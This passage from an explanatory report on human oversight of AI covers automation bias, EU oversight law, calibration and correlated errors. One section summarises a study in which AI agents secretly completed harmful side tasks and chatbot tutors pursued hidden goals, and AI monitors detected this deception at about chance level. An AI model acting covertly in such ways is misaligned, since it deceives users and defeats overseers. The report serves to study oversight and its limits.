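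Some of the people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same error alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people find most tempting. Even so, participants were poor at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right answer as a false alarm, the formula used for the airport screener gives a sensitivity of about 0.6, compared with 2.7 for the weaker of the two screeners.

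This has consequences for when a supervisor is useful. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, $w$ the share of wrong answers that the supervisor rejects, and $r$ the share of right answers that the supervisor rejects. Rejecting answers removes at most $ew$ errors per case and adds $(1-e)r$, so it can reduce errors only if

$$e > \frac{r}{r+w}$$

In the first experiment, $r$ was 7.3% and $w$ was 20.2%, so the chatbot would have to be wrong more than about 27% of the time before people corrected more errors than they introduced. A supervisor with a fixed level of skill therefore becomes less useful as the machine improves, and eventually makes the results worse. The 27% threshold applies only to these puzzles. It also treats all errors as equally serious, whereas catching one disaster may outweigh introducing many small mistakes.

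Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence, which was 77% with it and 65% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

People also become less likely to admit that they don't know an answer when AI advice is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a preprint by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), tested this with questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong, so following it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In the first study, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the model and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%.

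The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries do in search engines. In that study, people declined to answer 35% of questions without advice and 1% with it. In another study, average confidence rose from 30% to 76% with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, wrong AI advice gave people unjustified confidence in their answers. In some conditions, people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so they could expect to gain by answering only when they were more than 50% sure. With AI advice, their average confidence under these terms was 74%, so answering made sense to them. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may also change the threshold at which people decide that they know enough to answer, but the results can be explained more simply, without a change in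 threshold. Better models answered most of the film questions correctly, so the study shows how people respond to wrong advice but doesn't measure how often they will receive it.

### What improves supervision?

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people supervised the machine better when they were paid for accuracy and told immediately whether each answer was right. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

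| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Sensitivity | Chatbot error rate above which rejections can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 | 27% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | 38% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | 16% |

People rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, so they did not simply become more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. By contrast, people given a 30-second time limit in the second experiment followed 67% of the chatbot's right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, so their rejections did not indicate which answers were wrong.

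Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Payment alone had much less effect in the film studies. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the stakes before every question, the share of questions they declined with AI available rose from 2% to 8%, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. The tasks may account for some of this difference, because a motivated person can check a puzzle by working it out but can't recover a forgotten detail, such as the colour of a uniform, by trying harder.

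In jobs such as medicine, where feedback is slow or missing, one solution is to plant known errors. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards that the weapon was not real. This gives screeners feedback and makes them expect to find something.

In a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the system didn't flag). A warning can prompt someone to check an instruction, but there is no instruction to check when the system misses a problem. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, reports that making people responsible for their accuracy also reduced automation bias in simulated flights. The participants in those flights were students, which may explain why the same approach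 did not help Mosier's professional pilots, who already had good reason to feel responsible.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the advice. People slowed down in these ways relied less on wrong advice than people who received advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses features by user satisfaction would probably remove those designs.

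Answering before seeing a machine's advice can also lead people to reject good advice. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that committing to an answer makes people more attached to it. Answering first therefore suits tasks in which following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice. It also keeps people in practice, which could slow the loss of skill.

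Explanations can make people worse at catching an AI's errors, even though they are the remedy designers suggest most often. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The MIT Media Lab reports that deceptive explanations can strengthen belief in false claims, and that in some cases people who were confident in their own knowledge were influenced more. Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, and such explanations are persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

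Explanations do help if they make an answer easier to check. In maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking the route much quicker than solving the maze. A reader can check an AI's legal answer more easily if the AI highlights the clause the answer depends on than if it adds a paragraph of general reasoning, most of which the reader would have to take on trust.

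A machine can also show its confidence in each output. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch suggests showing radiologists the probability of each output. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and that they judge an answer's reliability better when its wording expresses the model's uncertainty. This depends on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Many language models state high confidence, and wording based on it would reassure people about wrong answers too.

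### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and education. Software that grades students' work can fall into this group. The article is mainly addressed to the companies that develop these systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

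- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Laws rarely name automation bias, but asking people to be aware of it is weak protection because awareness training did not reduce errors of omission. The article sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch. An overseer could understand the system, know about automation bias and have a working stop button, and still approve four out of every five wrong answers.

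The law is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. Separate confirmation is important because in Skitka's 2000 study, two-person crews missed as many problems and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. If two people check independently and each has a 20% chance of catching an error, together they would catch 36% of errors. Most of this gain would disappear if they tended to miss the same errors.

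These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or grading, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

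Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. An organisation might try to avoid this by having an employee approve whatever a computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

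Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022 and concluded that people cannot do what most of them require. He proposed that a government agency should have to show that its oversight works before it uses an algorithm. Judging by the experiments, an agency could do this by giving overseers some cases with known errors and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they reject.

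## Can people and machines make up for each other's errors?

Pairing a person with a machine reduces errors only if the two go wrong on different cases and someone can tell which to believe. Suppose a doctor and a program are each right on 80 of 100 cases. If they fail on the same 20, choosing between their answers cannot help. If they never fail on the same case, someone who always knew which to believe would get all 100 right, but someone who tossed a coin each time would still average 80.

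*Complementarity* means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. This is a harder standard to meet than doing better than the person alone, and much of the apparent disagreement about human-AI teams comes from confusing the two standards.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI could make up for each other's errors on questions about long texts, web research, advanced science and deceptive AI assistants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. Three to five people, from a pool of 420 recruited online, also answered each question. On the 952 questions in the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

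The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers tried several rules for choosing an answer based on confidence, such as using the human answer when the AI was unsure and the people were not. The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the gain may be due to chance.

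Questions that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it got 37.7% right and people got 35.2% right, so handing one of these questions to a person mostly replaced one unreliable answer with another. Choosing perfectly between the two answers would have scored 53.3%, but the best rule based on confidence scored 41.8%. Learning-to-defer methods, which also predict whether the person will be right, might get closer to 53.3%.

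On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers often measure this kind of discrimination by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC was about 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 questions but about 0.50 on 306 conversations in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving its user. In one group of 106 records, 71 showed an AI agent secretly completing a harmful task alongside its assigned one. GPT-5-mini judged 59.4% of these records correctly, less than the 67% it would have scored by calling every record suspicious.

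People and the AI did have different strengths. In one task, chatbots posing as tutors had a hidden goal. People noticed social manipulation, such as steering the user towards finding a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links. In web research, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI was better at connecting several facts. Sorting questions by type might therefore work better than sorting them by confidence. Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns after the fact, in small groups of questions, and have not tested sorting by type.

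One of two methods tested for helping people with questions the AI was unsure about showed them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. People had mostly adopted good suggestions without getting better at rejecting bad ones, the same over-reliance seen in other studies of supervision. When people's answers were combined by majority vote, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

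In the other method, the AI split each question into parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This method got none of the 17 deception questions right. The AI had split up the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked anyone whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

These results come from one small model and non-expert participants. The participants could also use other AI tools, which may have made their errors more like the model's. Experts might add more. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study of skin disease in which non-experts deferred to an AI's wrong diagnoses but clinicians caught its errors.

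### Better than people, or better than both?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* reports that teams often fell short on decisions but showed more promise in other kinds of work. In the meta-analysis, that work was creating content such as text or images.

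Teams of a person and an AI tended to outperform both members when the person was more accurate, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the machine is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, teams that outperform both members at making decisions have probably become rarer.

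Breast screening is one of the clearest successes. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

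| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. The second row matters most, because cancers that appear between screenings include those that the readers missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra cancers found at screening may include some that would never have caused harm. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the AI-supported method is about as safe as the standard one and takes much less work, but weaker evidence that it is safer.

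MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can match or beat radiologists without it, which agrees with the meta-analysis. Whether they also beat the AI alone is unknown, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone. The trial also used the AI's score differently from Xu and colleagues. A low score reduced the number of human readings from two to one, so a radiologist could still find the cancer if the score was wrong.

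### What makes a useful adviser?

An adviser with a worse record can be more useful if its confidence shows which answers to trust. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, and equally often whether or not the machine is right. A machine that is right 75% of the time but always equally confident can raise the person's accuracy only to 75%, because the best policy is to follow it every time. Another machine is right only 60% of the time, but is always confident when right and unsure when wrong. Following it when it is confident and ignoring it otherwise gives

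$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 84\%$$

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out this trade-off for machines whose discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, is imperfect. They then tested it with 110 people who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person had one of five AI advisers. People gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own.

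| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The last adviser was right no more often than the people it advised, yet it helped them as much as the best of the more accurate advisers. With either of the two advisers whose AUC was 0.99, people did better than they or the adviser could alone. They also came fairly close to the accuracy that perfect use of the advice would have given, which by the same calculation as above is roughly 84% in the fourth row and 81% in the fifth.

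The experiment made it easy for people to use advice well. They saw the right answer after every round, and the researchers could set the adviser's discrimination as they wished. Developers of real systems can't set discrimination so freely, because improving it usually means changing the model or its training.

### Can distorted confidence help?

If people give good advice too little weight, overstating the machine's confidence might correct this. Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 and found that it improved people's final answers, even when the AI's original confidence was well calibrated. But it works only when people would otherwise use the advice too little. People who already follow most of a chatbot's wrong answers would probably follow even more of them if the chatbot seemed more confident.

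People can also learn to correct for the distortion. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right from its stated confidence alone. With an overconfident AI, their judgments were correct 55% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 87% in the last ten. With a well-calibrated AI, they improved from 62% to 86%. Regular users could therefore learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence quite quickly, at least if they find out straight away whether each answer was right, as these participants did.

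This learning has limits. When the researchers reversed the signal, so that low confidence meant the AI was probably right, people reached only 69% in the last ten rounds. By the researchers' criterion, 44% of them never learned the pattern.

Understating a machine's confidence may teach people to be less overconfident. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show signs of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. In a later test without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated, and its calibration error had fallen by about a third. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 points in all three groups.

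The first group had apparently learned to state less extreme probabilities, without getting noticeably better than the others at telling the cells apart. Participants also took the final test without AI, so it does not show that understated confidence improves decisions made with a machine's help.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a well-calibrated adviser can mislead someone who doesn't know what its advice is based on. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own opinions even though the two overlapped, which is called *correlation neglect*.

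Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), a report on an MIT study from the same year, describes an echo chamber in which an AI repeats what people already think and makes them surer of it. According to the report, adjusting people's trust in the AI raised their joint performance by 2.6 percentage points.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence as separate clues, some held by the person, some by the AI and some by both. The *overlap*, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. *Trust*, $\beta$, is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence compared with the weight a rational person would give it.

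Suppose a doctor has three equally good, independent clues, and the AI has only one of them. If she treats its advice as new information, she counts that clue twice. In the researchers' model, this would lower her accuracy from 80% to about 78.6%. A short calculation shows that this is the largest loss double counting can cause a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone, when $\beta = 1$. The direct harm to her accuracy is therefore small, but she would also be more confident than before.

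A more capable AI can make this problem worse if its extra clues are ones the person already has. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, this can happen when

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}$$

If a person fully trusts the AI, double counting becomes a danger once they already have more than half of the AI's clues. With less trust ($\beta = 0.285$), it becomes a danger only at about 86%, so distrust gives some protection.

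That value of 0.285 is Kong and colleagues' estimate from an earlier experiment, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 points, even though people gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone would still have done better than people did with its help.

The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence about distrust than about echo chambers, because the overlap was too small to estimate well how people allowed for it. Nobody in the experiment received help in adjusting their trust. The 2.6-point gain comes from a simulation of what people would have achieved with GPT-4o if they had given its advice the best weight, and the simulated gain with Llama was almost zero.

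People can underuse advice for different reasons. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher says that fact-checkers mostly overrated their own information, while radiologists mostly treated the AI as less accurate than it was. Showing the AI's track record might help the radiologists but do less for the fact-checkers, who would need better feedback on their own judgement.

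*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier theoretical paper from the same MIT group, models what happens as AI improves. It finds that if people do not get better at using the AI's advice, the AI alone eventually beats the team at any level of overlap. When overlap is low, the team does best for a period before that, but when overlap is high, the best decision-maker changes directly from the person to the AI. These conclusions depend on a simplified model, but the GPT-4o result fits them.

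In this model, people remain useful because they have information that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists improved when given background information about patients. Yet *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports that AI advice can reduce the value of such information. Without AI, a patient's clinical history helped radiologists most in the cases where it was most valuable. This pattern reversed when the AI's prediction appeared alongside the history.

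### Shared errors

Organisations can also combine several people or several machines, for example by averaging their estimates. Suppose each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from the errors they share. For ten judges, the variance of the average is $0.1s^2$ if their errors are independent and $0.64s^2$ if the correlation is 0.6. Two independent judges would do better than the ten correlated ones, with a variance of $0.5s^2$. At that correlation, adding more judges can't bring the variance below $0.6s^2$.

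The study of human committees and AI mentioned at the start of the report found a correlation of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and a model. If the same figures applied to errors in numerical estimates, the average of two equally accurate models would have an error variance of $0.80s^2$, where $s^2$ is the error variance of each alone. The average of a person and an equally accurate model would have an error variance of about $0.71s^2$. The advantage of pairing a person with a model shrinks or disappears if the person is much less accurate than the model, and it can also disappear if the person sees the model's answer first and copies its errors.

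Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than one might expect. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

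Some of the similarity between models' errors may come from the tests. Many models can choose the same tempting wrong option, as many people can, and a mistake in the answer key means that good models are all marked wrong for the same correct answer. But an organisation that asks a second model to check the first should still expect it to miss many of the first model's errors.

### When everyone uses the same program

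Shared errors can also affect competing organisations. Economists call it a *monoculture* when many organisations rely on one algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop variety and can lose everything to a single disease. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and never breaks down.

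In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, two good and one bad, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a program that both can buy. A recruiter ranks the bad applicant last 50% of the time, second 30% of the time and first 20% of the time. For the program, these figures are 50%, 45% and 5%. The order of the two good applicants is random. The table shows how likely a firm is to hire the bad applicant.

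| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 24% | 26.6% |
| This firm uses the program | 13.5% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the program, whatever the other firm does. But if both buy it, each has a 25% chance of a bad hire, compared with 24% if both had kept their recruiters. When both use the program, the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on the same list, and 45% of the time that is the bad applicant. With separate recruiters, the second firm would have its own recruiter's opinion of the remaining applicants.

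The loss in this example is small and would disappear if the program were better by a wider margin. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such losses are possible, but measuring how common they are would require data from whole markets.

Monoculture can also concentrate harm on particular people. If five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 100,000. But if they all use the same program, they will all reject the same 10%.

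### One correction for every copy

Shared errors have an advantage too, because one correction can fix every copy of a program. Shared errors may also be easier to find. Suppose an error occurs once in a million decisions. A person who makes 2,000 decisions a year would make it about once in 500 years. Copies of a program that together make ten million decisions a year would make it about ten times a year, and one team could search all their records.

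Correcting a program after it makes errors works best when the errors are visible and the first few do limited harm. A hiring program's developer may never learn that it rejected good applicants. If a single error could be catastrophic, the correction comes too late. A correction can also fail to solve the problem, as Waymo's school-bus update did.

A central update can spread an error. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company later said it would release such updates in stages. Staged releases limit the damage from a bad correction, but they also delay good ones, leaving the old error in most copies for longer.
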